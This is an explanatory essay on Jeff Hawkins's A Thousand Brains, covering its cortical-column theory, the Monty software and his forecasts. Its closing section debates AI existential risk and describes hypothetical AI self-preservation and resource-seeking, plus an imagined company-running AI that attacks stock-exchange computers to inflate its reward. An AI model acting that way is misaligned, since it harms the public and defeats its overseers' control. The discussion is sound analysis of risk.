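# Jeff Hawkins's A Thousand Brains (2021): its theory of intelligence, its forecasts and its case against AI existential risk

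## The theory: cortical columns, reference frames and voting

*A Thousand Brains* (2021) is a book about the brain and machine intelligence by Jeff Hawkins, an American engineer and neuroscientist. Hawkins made his fortune in handheld computers, co-founding Palm, where he co-created the PalmPilot organiser, and later Handspring. He was already interested in the brain before then. In 1986 he entered the biophysics programme at the University of California, Berkeley, which rejected his proposal for a doctorate on a theory of the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain. He returned to the subject in 2002, when he founded the Redwood Neuroscience Institute. In 2005 he co-founded Numenta, a company that studies the neocortex in order to build machines on the same principles.

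Hawkins's first book, *On Intelligence* (2004), written with Sandra Blakeslee, describes the brain as a memory system that predicts. The neocortex stores sequences of patterns and uses them to anticipate the next input. Its regions form a hierarchy, and the higher ones predict over longer stretches of time or across more of the senses. Prediction is still central to the 2021 book, but Hawkins now treats each cortical column, a small patch of neocortex running through its full thickness, as a complete learning unit. In the earlier book he had treated a column as something like one state in a larger machine.

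The book has three parts. The first sets out the theory of the brain in seven chapters. The second covers machine intelligence and its supposed dangers. The third covers human intelligence, including false beliefs, the risks that people pose to themselves, and how knowledge might outlast humanity. The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins wrote the foreword and called the book "nothing short of exhilarating", according to Hachette Book Group's page for *A Thousand Brains* (2021).

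### One algorithm for the whole neocortex

The human neocortex is about 2.5 mm thick and, spread flat, about the size of a large dinner napkin. Hawkins calls it the organ of intelligence. He calls the rest of the brain the old brain and regards it as the source of drives and emotions.

The theory starts from the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's 1978 proposal that every part of the neocortex performs the same basic function. He inferred this from the neocortex's anatomy, which is similar everywhere. On this view, a visual region differs from a language region mainly in the input it receives. The repeating unit is the cortical column. In *A Framework for Intelligence and Cortical Function Based on Grid Cells*, Hawkins, Lewis and colleagues (2019) describe a column as covering about one square millimetre, but stress that it has no physical border and that the term is a convenience. On the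 Lex Fridman Podcast (episode *Jeff Hawkins*), Hawkins put the number of columns in a human brain at about 150,000 and compared them to grains of rice stacked side by side.

Hawkins gives several reasons for accepting Mountcastle's proposal. The detailed circuits look much alike in regions for vision, touch and language, although some regions have more of certain cells and a few have a cell type that others lack. The human neocortex expanded within a few million years, which is long enough for evolution to copy one circuit many times but probably too short for several complicated new ones to evolve. The neocortex is also plastic, and in blind people the regions that normally handle vision take on other work. Finally, people write computer programs and make ice cream, though no circuit can have evolved for either.

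Plasticity is arguably the best of these arguments, because the same tissue does a different job when its input changes. Anatomical similarity is weaker evidence, since circuits can share a general plan and still compute different things. Even if all the arguments succeed, they don't show what the common algorithm is. Hawkins, Ahmad and Cui (2017) concede in *A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning the Structure* that Mountcastle's hypothesis remains controversial, partly because nobody has identified what a column does, and they propose an answer.

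### One finger on a coffee cup

Hawkins defines intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world, and he treats prediction as the sign that a model exists. If someone picks up a familiar coffee cup and it is weightless or has a second handle, they notice at once, which shows that they already expected something else without thinking about it. Failed predictions also show where the model needs correcting.

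Hawkins, Ahmad and Cui develop the point with a thought experiment. A coffee cup sits inside a black box, and a person reaches in with one finger. If the finger first touches a curved rim, the person can't yet identify the object, because bowls and jars have rims too. The finger then moves to a smooth side and a handle. After a few touches the person recognises a cup and can predict what the finger will feel next. The brain must combine each sensation with a record of where on the cup the finger was, because touch alone would not be enough.

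The three authors write the requirement as a rough equation, which in simplified form reads:

current location on the object + orientation of the object + movement → predicted new location

The location has to be relative to the cup, because a person can turn the cup and still predict correctly where the handle will be. A coordinate system attached to an object is a reference frame. Each fingertip touches a different part of the cup, so the brain needs a separate location for each. Hawkins, Ahmad and Cui infer that individual columns calculate these locations, in the areas that map the skin in fine detail.

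Some steps in this argument are more secure than others. Predicting a touch seems to require some record of the finger's place on the cup, but this does not show that each column works out that place for itself. Hawkins and his co-authors expected part of the signal to come from other regions over long-range connections.

Their model column has two layers. The input layer receives the sensed feature and its location, and a particular set of its cells represents the combination, such as "curved edge at the top of the cup". The output layer represents the whole object with a pattern that stays the same while the finger moves. After one touch, the output layer represents every known object with that feature at that location. Each further touch rules out the objects that do not fit. If the first touch fits a cup or a bowl, and the second fits a cup or a jug, only the cup remains.

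Hawkins and his colleagues tested this in computer simulations with up to 500 artificial objects. Each object had ten features at ten locations, and many features were common to several objects. A single column of 2,400 input cells and 4,096 output cells recognised up to 400 objects without error. In one example it needed 11 touches. It still recognised objects when noise corrupted a fifth of the sensory signal or two fifths of the location signal. An idealised observer without location information needed many more touches and could not tell some objects apart. However, the researchers supplied the location signal to the network themselves, so the simulations cannot show that brain tissue computes one.

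### Grid cells as the source of location

Hawkins turned to grid cells for the missing signal. These neurons are in the entorhinal cortex, an area beside the hippocampus, and track where an animal is in its surroundings. Each grid cell fires at many places in a room, which form a regular triangular lattice. Cells whose lattices have the same spacing and orientation make up a module. Because the lattice repeats, activity in one module matches many places, but the combined activity of several modules with different spacings identifies a single place.

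As a simplified example, suppose an animal walks along a straight corridor and has one module that repeats every 3 steps and another that repeats every 5. Step 7 has the code (1, 2), the remainders when 7 is divided by 3 and by 5. No other step among the first fifteen has that code. If the animal walks four more steps, each module adds four and wraps round, giving (2, 1), the code for step 11. Real modules work in two dimensions, and their combined capacity grows exponentially with the number of modules. Ten modules with 20 positions each could encode about 20¹⁰ locations, or some ten trillion.

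Neuroscientists call this updating path integration. It relies on the brain's copy of its own movement commands, so it works in the dark and in places the animal has never visited. When the animal enters another familiar room, the modules align differently, which gives each room its own set of codes.

Hawkins, Lewis and colleagues apply the scheme for a rat in a room to a fingertip on a cup. The cup has its own set of locations. Some have a feature, such as the rim, and others are empty, such as the gap inside the handle, which a finger can still pass through. Grid-like cells in the fingertip's column would update the location with every movement, and the column would learn which feature is at each location. The paper also predicts a new type of neuron, the displacement cell, which would compute the difference between two locations. If these are two points on the cup, the difference is the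 movement from one to the other. They can also be the same physical point located in two reference frames, such as the cup's and that of a logo printed on it, and the difference then gives the logo's position on the cup.

The argument for grid cells in particular is that their mechanism is intricate and older than the neocortex, so evolution more likely copied it than invented a second one. This is plausible but unproven. Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay (2025) accept in *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* that the neocortex may use some other mechanism for its reference frames, and write that a failure to find grid-like cells would not disprove the theory's main conjectures. The theory does require the reference frames themselves.

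### Several fingers: voting

With five fingers in the black box, a single grasp is often enough to identify an object. The columns for the thumb and index finger receive different features at different locations, so comparing those would not help, but both fingers are touching the same object. In the model, long-range connections therefore link the columns' output layers, which represent the object. If the thumb's column has narrowed the possibilities to cup or bowl, and the index finger's column to cup or jug, the connections strengthen "cup" in both and the alternatives fade. Hawkins calls this voting. In the example where one column needed 11 touches, three columns needed four. In further tests, a network with enough columns could identify even easily confused objects from a single touch.

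Voting also offers an answer to the old question of how the brain merges sight and touch into one perception. In the theory, the brain has hundreds of models of the cup, probably thousands, some visual and some tactile, and a person perceives their consensus. No master model includes both the cup's look and its feel. The "thousand" in the theory's name refers to the many models of any one thing. *A Thousand Brains*, a review in The Humanist, gives the true number as about 150,000, but that is the number of columns.

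The more usual view is that the first cortical region detects simple features such as edges, the next combines them, and whole objects appear only several levels up. Many artificial neural networks are organised the same way. The anatomy only partly fits this view. Hawkins, Lewis and colleagues cite one estimate that about 40 per cent of all possible connections between regions exist, far more than a pure hierarchy would need. Some of them directly link the lowest regions for sight, touch and hearing. These links make more sense if the regions represent whole objects, such as cups, than if they represent only edges and pressures, which would leave them little to agree on. The connections are well documented, but the idea that they carry votes is an interpretation. So is Hawkins's suggestion, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, that people are conscious only of the outcome of the vote, which would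 explain why a cup looks steady although the eyes move about three times a second.

### Thinking as movement

The model also allows input that does not come from the skin and movement that is not of the body. A column far from the senses might receive a word or an equation that another region has already recognised, and the "movement" might be a verb or a mathematical operation. A person working through a proof would then be moving between locations in a space of expressions. Hawkins, Lewis and colleagues name three conditions for success: the column must find the right number of dimensions for the space, learn how each operation changes the location, and attach what it knows to particular locations. On this account, a person who gets stuck on an equation and then tries a different operator has found a better way to move through the space.

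This extension again rests on Mountcastle's argument that if the regions for language have the same circuitry as the regions for touch, they should work in the same way. Hawkins, Ahmad and Cui add that people find a list easier to memorise when they imagine its items in physical places, which is suggestive at best. The weak point is the first condition. Unlike a cup, which has three dimensions whether or not anyone has learned them, an abstract idea has no dimensions fixed in advance. The 2019 paper states the requirement but gives no mechanism for meeting it.

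### Grid-like signals in the neocortex

In 2017 Hawkins, Ahmad and Cui wrote that they had no direct evidence of grid-like cells in every column. Two years later, Hawkins, Lewis and colleagues cited several experiments that had found signs of them in some parts of the neocortex. The most direct experiments used electrodes. Joshua Jacobs and colleagues recorded single neurons in people during a navigation task and reported grid-like firing in frontal cortex. Xiaoyang Long and Sheng-Jia Zhang found cells with the properties of grid cells and place cells in the part of the rat's neocortex that handles touch, close to where the theory predicts them.

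The other experiments used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity. A triangular lattice looks the same after a 60-degree turn, so if grid cells are active, the signal should rise and fall six times as a person's direction of movement goes through a full circle. Christian Doeller and colleagues reported this pattern in 2010. In 2016 Alexandra Constantinescu and colleagues found it in people moving through a set of learned concepts, and that result is the main early support for treating thought as movement.

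Liang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Distance and grid-like codes support the navigation of abstract social space*, also found a grid-like signal in prefrontal cortex. *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system* reports one there for knowledge about emotions, though with only 18 participants. The closest match to the theory comes from Yu, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps*. Their participants learned how coloured circles were arranged within a larger object, and a grid-like signal in parietal cortex tracked the arrangement. This is a reference frame attached to an object, like the one the theory proposes for a cup.

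The sixfold signal in all the fMRI results is only indirect evidence of something grid-like. *Quantitative modeling of the emergence of macroscopic grid-like representations* (2024) points out that nobody knows exactly how a population of grid cells would produce it. The paper's simulations favour an explanation in which the cells also respond to head direction, in line with the grid's axes, and they show that the signal's strength depends heavily on the route a person takes.

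Researchers outside Numenta have come to similar ideas. In *Are Grid-Like Representations a Component of All Perception and Cognition?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue that grid responses may occur throughout the brain wherever a task involves real or mental navigation. They call their account speculative. Two of the four authors, Long and Zhang, made the rat recordings.

The theory also requires every column to have reference frames centred on objects, and it places the grid-like cells in layer 6, deep in the cortex. Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay, in a text they revised in August 2026, write that there is still no conclusive evidence for either. The experiments are hard because the animal must be awake and exploring an object it knows well while researchers record many deep cells at once. Identifying a grid cell also usually takes minutes, longer than an animal spends on one object.

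### Objections

Tali Sharot, reviewing the book for the New York Times in April 2021, praised its account of neuroanatomy but objected that the theory "has yet to be empirically tested" and that Hawkins says little about how it could explain language and thought. Both complaints were fair. The book's chapter on concepts, language and high-level thinking is only some twenty pages long. The studies of social and emotional knowledge have since added a little support on concepts, but none of them tests language. The South China Morning Post's *In A Thousand Brains, Jeff Hawkins presents his theory of intelligence* is more favourable. It reports Hawkins's view that the theory is incomplete but fits the data so well that others will fill in the details, as genetics did for Darwin. The comparison holds only if the framework is right, which is still in question.

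Hawkins's division between the old brain and the neocortex has also drawn objections. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher sympathetic to much of the theory, has explained why it irritates neuroscientists. Hawkins describes a crocodile as having roughly a human's old brain and no proper neocortex. But crocodiles and birds have a pallium, a structure closely related to the neocortex, and one comparison of birds with primates found no obvious difference in intelligence when the number of neurons was equal. The cells of the pallium are arranged differently in space, but the algorithm depends on the types of cell and how they connect. Thinking also involves the thalamus, basal ganglia, hippocampus and cerebellum, and in humans the thalamus and cerebellum grew along with the neocortex.

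Byrnes considers Hawkins right in spirit but draws the boundary differently. He separates a learning subsystem, which is useless at birth and improves with experience, from structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning subsystem includes the neocortex or pallium, the hippocampus, the amygdala, and parts of the basal ganglia, thalamus and cerebellum. He traces it back to the earliest vertebrates and holds that humans merely have an unusually large one. This keeps the idea that intelligence comes from a general learning algorithm but drops the claim that the algorithm belongs to the neocortex alone. Hawkins's argument about AI risk relies on a neocortex without goals of its own, and a learning system that includes the amygdala and part of the basal ganglia fits that description less neatly.

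### The 2025 extension

The newest version of the theory is somewhat closer to the critics' view because it gives the thalamus a substantial role. Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay wrote it at the Thousand Brains Project, the nonprofit that develops Monty, software based on the theory. They tried to explain connections that the original version left out, including those that pass through the thalamus and those that run up and down between regions.

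When a person tilts their head, the image of the coffee cup rotates on the retina, yet they still recognise the cup. The brain must therefore correct for the rotation before it compares the input with its stored model. The authors propose that cells in the thalamus, which textbooks describe as simple relays, do this separately for each column. Each relay cell would receive several neighbouring inputs and pass on only the one selected by a signal from the column. Some evidence supports this. Researchers have found relay cells in adult mice that receive input from multiple retinal cells, and recordings from tilted monkeys revealed neurons in the first visual region whose response to an edge stayed the same despite the tilt. The selecting mechanism is a conjecture, and the authors admit that neurons do not normally behave this way.

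Their second proposal gives the hierarchical connections a new purpose, learning how objects make up other objects. While a person looks at a logo on a cup, a lower region represents the logo and a higher region the cup. The upward connection conveys that a logo is at this point on the cup, and the downward connection conveys which part of the logo to expect there. The brain learns how the logo's locations correspond to the cup's one location at a time. This amends the 2019 account, in which a single displacement could fix the logo's place. A logo that bends halfway along has no single angle, but people still learn it in a few glances.

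Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay call the neocortex a "heterarchy", a system that is only partly hierarchical, because every region can recognise whole objects from its own input and also passes results to others. They had not yet tested their account of composite objects in a computational model. To test their account of the thalamus, they suggest an experiment on border-ownership cells, visual neurons that respond to an edge only when it lies at a certain place on an object. Such a cell should keep firing when a familiar object rotates in front of the animal, even though the edge's angle on the retina changes. A 2021 experiment by Tom Franken and John Reynolds gave some evidence of this, but it used squares, which look the same after a quarter turn.

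## The forecasts for machine intelligence and the project meant to fulfil them

If Hawkins is right about the neocortex, engineers should be able to build machines that work on the same principles. The second part of *A Thousand Brains* forecasts that they will build them, and that deep learning, the training of many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data, will not produce such machines. Hawkins has since helped to set up a project to build them, so readers can compare his forecasts with the progress of his own software as well as that of AI in general.

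### Four criteria for intelligence

Hawkins lists four things a machine must do to count as intelligent. He calls them a minimum for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machine intelligence as broad and flexible as a human's.

1. It learns continuously, and new knowledge does not erase old knowledge. A neuron in the brain learns a new pattern by forming synapses on one of its branches, which leaves the patterns on its other branches alone.
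2. It learns through movement. The movement can be virtual, such as following links on the internet or trying out the buttons of an app.
3. It has many models of each thing, which vote.
4. It stores knowledge in reference frames that suit any subject. A chess program has a reference frame, the board, but 64 squares are no help in learning how a stapler works.

All four concern what goes on inside the machine. Hawkins compares asking whether a machine is intelligent to asking whether a toaster contains a general-purpose computer or a custom chip, which nobody can tell without opening it. By his standard, a mouse is intelligent but the program that beat the world's best Go player is not.

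Hawkins already held part of this view in 2004. *Background*, lecture notes on *On Intelligence*, summarises that book as claiming that intelligence happens in the head and that behaviour cannot measure it. He objected then that neural networks neglected time. He added reference frames to his theory in 2016, and by 2021 his main objection was that neural networks have no sense of location and so can't learn the structure of things.

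### How the forecasts stand

In the book, Hawkins expects intelligent machines within two to three decades, between 2041 and 2051. He had been a little more optimistic in a 2019 podcast interview. According to a blog post about it, *Jeff Hawkins on neuromorphic AGI within 20 years*, he thought machines with human-like intelligence were less than 20 years away if he could persuade AI researchers to adopt his ideas. Most researchers have not adopted them. The 2021 forecast is later, but it does not include that condition.

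| Subject | Hawkins's wording in 2021 | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of intelligent machines | "probably in the next two to three decades" | Open |
| Deep learning | "does not put us on the path to creating truly intelligent machines" | Failing if it concerns what machines can do; no performance test can settle it if it concerns his definition |
| General-purpose AI | "most intelligent machines will be universal" | Largely met, but by deep learning |
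| Robotics | "robotics and AI will merge" (Lex Fridman Podcast) | Partly met, but by deep learning |
| Consciousness | machines that work like brains "will be conscious" | Untestable at present |
| Impact | larger in this century than computing's was in the last | Open |

Hawkins claims that deep-learning systems are not intelligent as he defines the word. He separately claims that they will never do the work that intelligent people do.

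No performance test can refute the claim about the definition, because the definition ignores performance. Hawkins makes his position harder still to refute when he writes that no deep-learning network will reach AGI "if the network doesn't model the world the way a brain does". If a network did reach AGI, he could reply that it must have learned to model the world that way, and researchers would have to look inside the network to check. His criteria don't require engineers to build the reference frames by hand, so training might produce them.

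The claim about work is a forecast, and it has fared badly. In the book Hawkins says that deep-learning systems have almost no flexibility, cannot devise new solutions to unexpected problems, and are not on the way to the abilities of a five-year-old. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its newest model. Agents still fall short on most of the projects, but they would not have improved this much if the technology were stuck.

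Mathematics is even harder to reconcile with the forecast, since an open problem has no known solution to copy. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (LessWrong, December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Hawkins wrote in 2021 that language networks could continue a few words into a convincing short paragraph, and that AI scientists disagreed about whether the networks knew anything or only remembered statistics. Whichever view is right, these systems have since produced original proofs.

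The evidence on vision fits Hawkins's diagnosis better. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text. This is roughly the weakness to expect from systems that learned mainly from text and have poor models of objects in space. Other explanations are possible, such as models receiving images in too little detail, and the scores are still high.

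Another argument concerns how much data a machine needs. In a later interview on The Jim Rutt Show, *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory*, the host pointed out that a teenager learns to drive with a few weeks' practice. Clay, who directs the Thousand Brains Project, agreed that deep networks could not do this, and added that her one-year-old son can copy an action after seeing it once. People do learn from far fewer examples, but a machine that needs many more may still end up doing the job, so the argument bears more on how efficiently deep learning learns than on what it can eventually do.

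**General-purpose AI.** Hawkins predicted that AI would follow the history of computers. Early computers did one job each, and general-purpose ones won because everyone could share the same design and the cost of improving it. He expected general-purpose AI to dominate in the latter part of this century. His economic reasoning has held up well, but the change has come decades earlier than he expected. He did not expect neural networks to produce it because he saw them as single-purpose tools, each able to learn Go or driving but not both.

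Something similar happened to his best-known earlier forecast. In 1992 he told several hundred senior Intel employees that billions of people would own a pocket-sized computer as their only computer. The only question, a slightly mocking one, was what anyone would use it for. He was right, but as Quach (2024) recalls in *The Gates Foundation backs an AI wildcard*, mobile phones soon overtook his own PalmPilot.

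**Robotics.** Hawkins expects the line between AI and robotics to disappear once AI researchers grasp the importance of movement and reference frames. The two fields are merging, but mostly because researchers have adapted networks trained on internet text and images to control robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, which is far from reliable but striking for a system that wasn't designed around a body.

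Hawkins supports his forecast about machine consciousness with a thought experiment. A person washes their car, and that evening someone resets their brain to its state that morning. Shown a video of themselves washing the car, they insist that they can't have been conscious at the time. Hawkins concludes that awareness depends on forming memories of one's thoughts and actions from moment to moment, so a machine that stored the states of its world model and could replay them would also be aware.

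People need memory to report a past experience, but the car-washing example does not show that memory makes the experience conscious. Hawkins himself says that the person was conscious while washing the car, and that the reset removed only their later knowledge of it. The condition is also easy to meet, since a programmer could make almost any software with a simple model of its surroundings log the model's states and play them back. Hawkins puts the burden of proof on those who think consciousness takes more than this, and admits that he cannot explain why pain hurts. Without an agreed test for consciousness, nobody can tell whether the forecast has come true.

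Hawkins's forecast about the impact of machine intelligence runs to the end of the century. It will be hard to judge even then, because he does not count today's AI as machine intelligence. If deep learning transformed society and brain-like machines never arrived, he would have correctly predicted the size of the change but attributed it to the wrong technology.

### The Thousand Brains Project

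Numenta worked on brain-based AI software for several years before making it public. The Gates Foundation, whose co-founder Bill Gates had reviewed *A Thousand Brains* in 2021, provided outside funding. Its grant record, *Thousand Brains Project* (2024), lists $2,690,496 over 24 months from May 2024 for an AI platform with affordable uses in global health. Hawkins told Quach that the foundation had approached Numenta. He said it saw limits in current AI and thought that systems that learn by sensing and moving would be useful in health work. Quach doubted that larger language models would become intelligent, but was not sure that Hawkins's ideas would work either.

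In November 2024 Numenta released the code under a licence that lets anyone use it, including commercially. In January 2025 it made the project a separate nonprofit, with Clay as executive director and a team of seven full-time employees. Hawkins became a research adviser and board member, and Numenta promised not to enforce its patents on the approach. Numenta itself kept working on deep learning, trying to make transformers, the type of network behind language models, faster and cheaper to run.

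The grant's 24 months ended around May 2026. Work on the theory continued at least until the August revision of *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0*. The project has always been tiny. Quach contrasted its grant with the tens of billions of dollars that large technology companies were spending on computers for neural networks. The narrow abilities of the project's software may therefore be due as much to the limited effort so far as to the idea.

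### How Monty recognises an object

The basic unit of the software, Monty, is the learning module, which corresponds to a cortical column. A sensor samples one small patch of an object at a time. For each patch, the module receives a location, the directions in which the surface faces and curves, and other features such as colour. During training, Monty stores these observations as points in a separate three-dimensional coordinate system for each object.

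To recognise something, Monty keeps a long list of hypotheses. Each consists of an object, the way it is turned, the sensor's present location on it and a score for the evidence. Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, give the rule for updating the location after a movement:

x_new = x_old + R⁻¹v

Here x is the location on the object, v is the sensor's movement through space, and R is the object's rotation under the hypothesis. Multiplying by R⁻¹ converts the movement into the object's own coordinates. Monty then compares what the sensor detects with what it has stored near the new location, and raises or lowers the evidence for the hypothesis depending on how well they match.

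In an invented example of this effect, a cereal box is 6 cm wide and 10 cm high, and Monty's sensor is at the centre of its front, 3 cm from the left edge and 5 cm from the bottom, or (3, 5). Monty has two hypotheses, that the box is standing up and that it has been turned 90 degrees anticlockwise onto its side, and each has an evidence score of 1.0. The sensor now moves 3 cm to the right.

- If the box is standing, the movement in the box's coordinates is (3, 0). The new location is (6, 5), on the edge, where the surface turns away.
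- If the box is on its side, the same movement is (0, −3) in the box's coordinates. The new location is (3, 2), still on the flat front.

The sensor finds an edge. The score for the standing box rises to, say, 1.8, and the score for the box on its side falls to 0.4.

Only a mismatch in the direction or curvature of the surface can lower a hypothesis's score. A matching colour raises it, but a wrong colour has no effect, because the designers wanted shape to matter more. Monty stops when one hypothesis leads all the others by a set margin, or after a limit such as 500 steps, when it selects the best one available. It works out the possible rotations from its first observation instead of choosing from a fixed list, so it can recognise an object at a new angle.

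Monty can also choose where to look. If the leading candidates are a mug and a soup can, it compares its stored models of the two and moves the sensor to where they differ most, the mug's handle. In testing, this raised accuracy only slightly, from 95.6 to 96.4 per cent. Several learning modules can also vote on what the object is. Unlike the columns in the 2017 model, they must agree on where it is and how it is turned as well. With more modules, Monty needed far fewer steps and was about as accurate.

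### Tests on household objects

Leadholm and colleagues trained Monty on 77 simulated household objects, each seen from 14 angles, and tested it under increasingly difficult conditions.

| Condition | Correctly identified | Median error in orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Angles seen in training | 98.6% | 0° |
| Noise added to the sensor's readings | 95.1% | 3° |
| New angles | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| Noise and new angles | 88.1% | 6° |
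| Noise, new angles and every object the same blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The last result is the most impressive, because many household objects have similar shapes, guessing would be right only 1.3 per cent of the time, and Monty had never seen any of the objects in the wrong colour.

The researchers also compared Monty with vision transformers, neural networks that process an image as a set of patches. For this test they fixed Monty's viewpoint so that it could not look behind an object. After a single view of each object, Monty identified about 50 per cent correctly, against about 30 per cent for a transformer trained from scratch. A transformer pre-trained on 14 million images learned to name the objects about as quickly as Monty but was much worse at judging their orientation. When the systems learned the objects one at a time, Monty retained the earlier ones with only a slight loss, while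 the pre-trained transformer largely forgot them.

The forgetting supports Hawkins's first criterion. But his colleagues' experiment contradicts the book's claim that a vision network must be retrained from scratch to recognise one more object. They adapted the pre-trained transformer to all 77 objects with a modest amount of extra training. The difficulty comes from learning objects one after another without revisiting the old ones.

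Leadholm and colleagues say that they are not trying to prove Monty superior to every other system, and their comparison could not prove that. They left out data augmentation, a common way to enlarge a small set of images by adding altered copies, so that both systems would receive the same data. They also calculate that Monty needed about 528 million times less computation to train than the pre-trained transformer. That figure includes all the computation used in the transformer's earlier training, although that training can serve many other tasks.

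Monty also starts with a large advantage over a transformer, because its designers gave it three-dimensional coordinates and a sensor that reports exactly where each point is, while a transformer has to learn any geometry it uses. The results are good evidence that explicit coordinates help a machine to recognise rigid objects from few examples, though robotics researchers had used related methods before. The tests cannot show that the brain has such coordinates or that they would work for abstract ideas.

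Every test took place in a simulator, with one unobstructed object at a time. During training, the researchers gave Monty each object's identity and orientation. Monty can in principle learn without these labels, but they did not test that. The computation needed to recognise an object also grows in proportion to the number of objects Monty has learned, which would become a problem well before it had learned as many as a child knows.

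Monty has all four features on Hawkins's list in a simple form, including the ability to add new objects without losing old ones. Hawkins would not call Monty an AGI, since the list is only a minimum and Monty's reference frames cover only physical shapes. A language model that can steer a humanoid robot may lack most of the four features. The contrast shows that having them predicts little about what a machine can do today.

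Hawkins wants, for example, a team of robots that can build a habitat on Mars and improvise when something goes wrong. On The Jim Rutt Show he imagined a robot that has no screwdriver and realises that a nail clipper might do. It would need to know how objects move, how their parts fit together and how its own actions change them. He expected the project's software to manage this eventually, but the 2025 tests covered none of the three.

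## The argument that intelligent machines are not an existential risk

In chapter 11 of *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins asks whether intelligent machines could become an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of civilisation. He concludes that they could not become one on their own. He addresses two fears. One is an intelligence explosion, in which machines build smarter machines at an increasing pace until people can no longer understand them. The other is goal misalignment, in which people cannot stop a machine from pursuing a goal that harms them.

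Hawkins accepts that people will misuse AI, and mentions surveillance, propaganda, election interference, and armed drones that an army could launch by the tens of thousands. He wants enforceable international agreements like those on chemical weapons. But he thinks misuse is unlikely to kill everyone, and he spends most of the chapter on machines that turn against humanity on their own. His case against that possibility has four premises.

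### Premise 1: intelligence is a map, and a map has no goals

Hawkins compares the neocortex's learned model of the world to a map. A map shows how to reach a village, but the traveller decides whether to go there and what to do on arrival. Likewise, the neocortex works out how to get things, but the desire for them comes from the old brain.

Hawkins considers the objection that indigenous peoples also felt secure until foreigners with better technology arrived and destroyed them, and that people today may be just as unable to imagine what a superior intelligence could do. He replies that greed and a desire for fame and dominance drove the invaders, and that these motives come from the old brain. He adds that imported diseases killed more people than the invaders did, and that germs have no intelligence. His point about motives is a serious answer, but the one about germs shows only that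 unintelligent things can be deadly, which is not in dispute.

The writer Sam Harris raised a similar objection in July 2021, when Hawkins appeared on *The Future of Intelligence*, an episode of the podcast Making Sense. According to *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, a listener's account, Harris argued that machines would think so much faster than people that even their makers would not understand them, and that there must be countless ways to cause a disaster by accident. Hawkins replied that worried people confuse intelligence with human behaviour. He expected intelligent machines to be more like smart computers, and said that people could build bad computers or bad cars but don't. The listener was not reassured, arguing that norms against building bad machines can collapse.

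Hawkins returned to the debate a few weeks later on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Harris had used the word "intuition", and Hawkins thought this was the cause of the disagreement. He said he was not relying on intuition, because he was describing a mechanism he understood and was building.

Not everyone who understands the mechanism agrees with Hawkins, which weakens this reply. Steven Byrnes accepts most of his account of the neocortex, including the claim that goals are separate from intelligence, but still thinks that machines built this way could cause human extinction by accident. Hawkins's expertise is also in how such a machine would model the world, and his theory explains much less about the part that would choose its goals.

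### Premise 2: machines have only the drives that people give them

Hawkins argues that animals have drives because those drives helped their ancestors leave more offspring, and that a machine that does not replicate or evolve will not suddenly want to dominate anyone. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* made much the same argument in 2019. Hawkins also expects machines not to mind being switched off unless someone gives them the equivalent of fear, so he would have no concerns about unplugging even a conscious one.

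The writer Calum Chace found Hawkins's argument surprisingly complacent. Chace objected that a machine with no goals would be rather pointless, and that a machine with any goal has a reason to stay in existence and gather resources, because both help it reach that goal. This tendency of very different goals to lead to the same subgoals does not depend on fear or evolution. AI researchers call it instrumental convergence and usually credit the idea to Steve Omohundro.

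Byrnes starts from Hawkins's own wish for useful machines, such as robots that build a habitat on Mars instead of lying in the sun. Hawkins uses an imaginary conversation to describe how goals work in people. The old brain is hungry, and the neocortex calmly reports two places with food, one along a river and the other across a field where tigers live. The word "tiger" alarms the old brain, and the neocortex drops that plan. Byrnes concludes that a machine needs an equivalent of the old brain, which he calls the Judge, to approve or reject the plans that its artificial neocortex proposes.

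Byrnes then asks what code an engineer should write for the Judge. It cannot be another intelligent system that understands the world, because that system would need goals of its own and the same problem would arise. So he assumes that the Judge is fairly simple. Suppose it somehow starts with the information that a finished Mars colony is good. The robot finds that it needs an oxygen machine, which needs a gear, which needs a lubricant that nobody packed. The Judge has no concept of a lubricant, so it can only learn, step by step, that certain patterns of activity in the neocortex tend to lead to other patterns that it has already marked as good.

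This arrangement can fail in two ways. First, the engineer may write a rule that only roughly matches what people want. Byrnes's example is a machine that runs a company and whose Judge assigns more value to a higher share price. For a year or two it makes good business decisions, while learning enough to plan an attack on the stock exchange's computers that would set the price to infinity. Second, even if the rule is right, the values that the Judge has learned for particular plans may come to differ from those the rule would assign to the plans' results.

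Byrnes finds an example of the second failure in Hawkins's own book, which has a section on how the neocortex can thwart the old brain and recommends doing so. Hawkins wants people to escape the motives that evolution gave them, yet he expects machines to keep following the motives that engineers give them. The comparison is awkward for Hawkins, but inexact. Byrnes himself thinks that a person who resists sweets is using one inborn drive, such as the wish for others' respect, against another. The human case therefore shows that a system with several drives can end up far from where any one of them would lead it, but not that a neocortex overrides inborn drives by itself.

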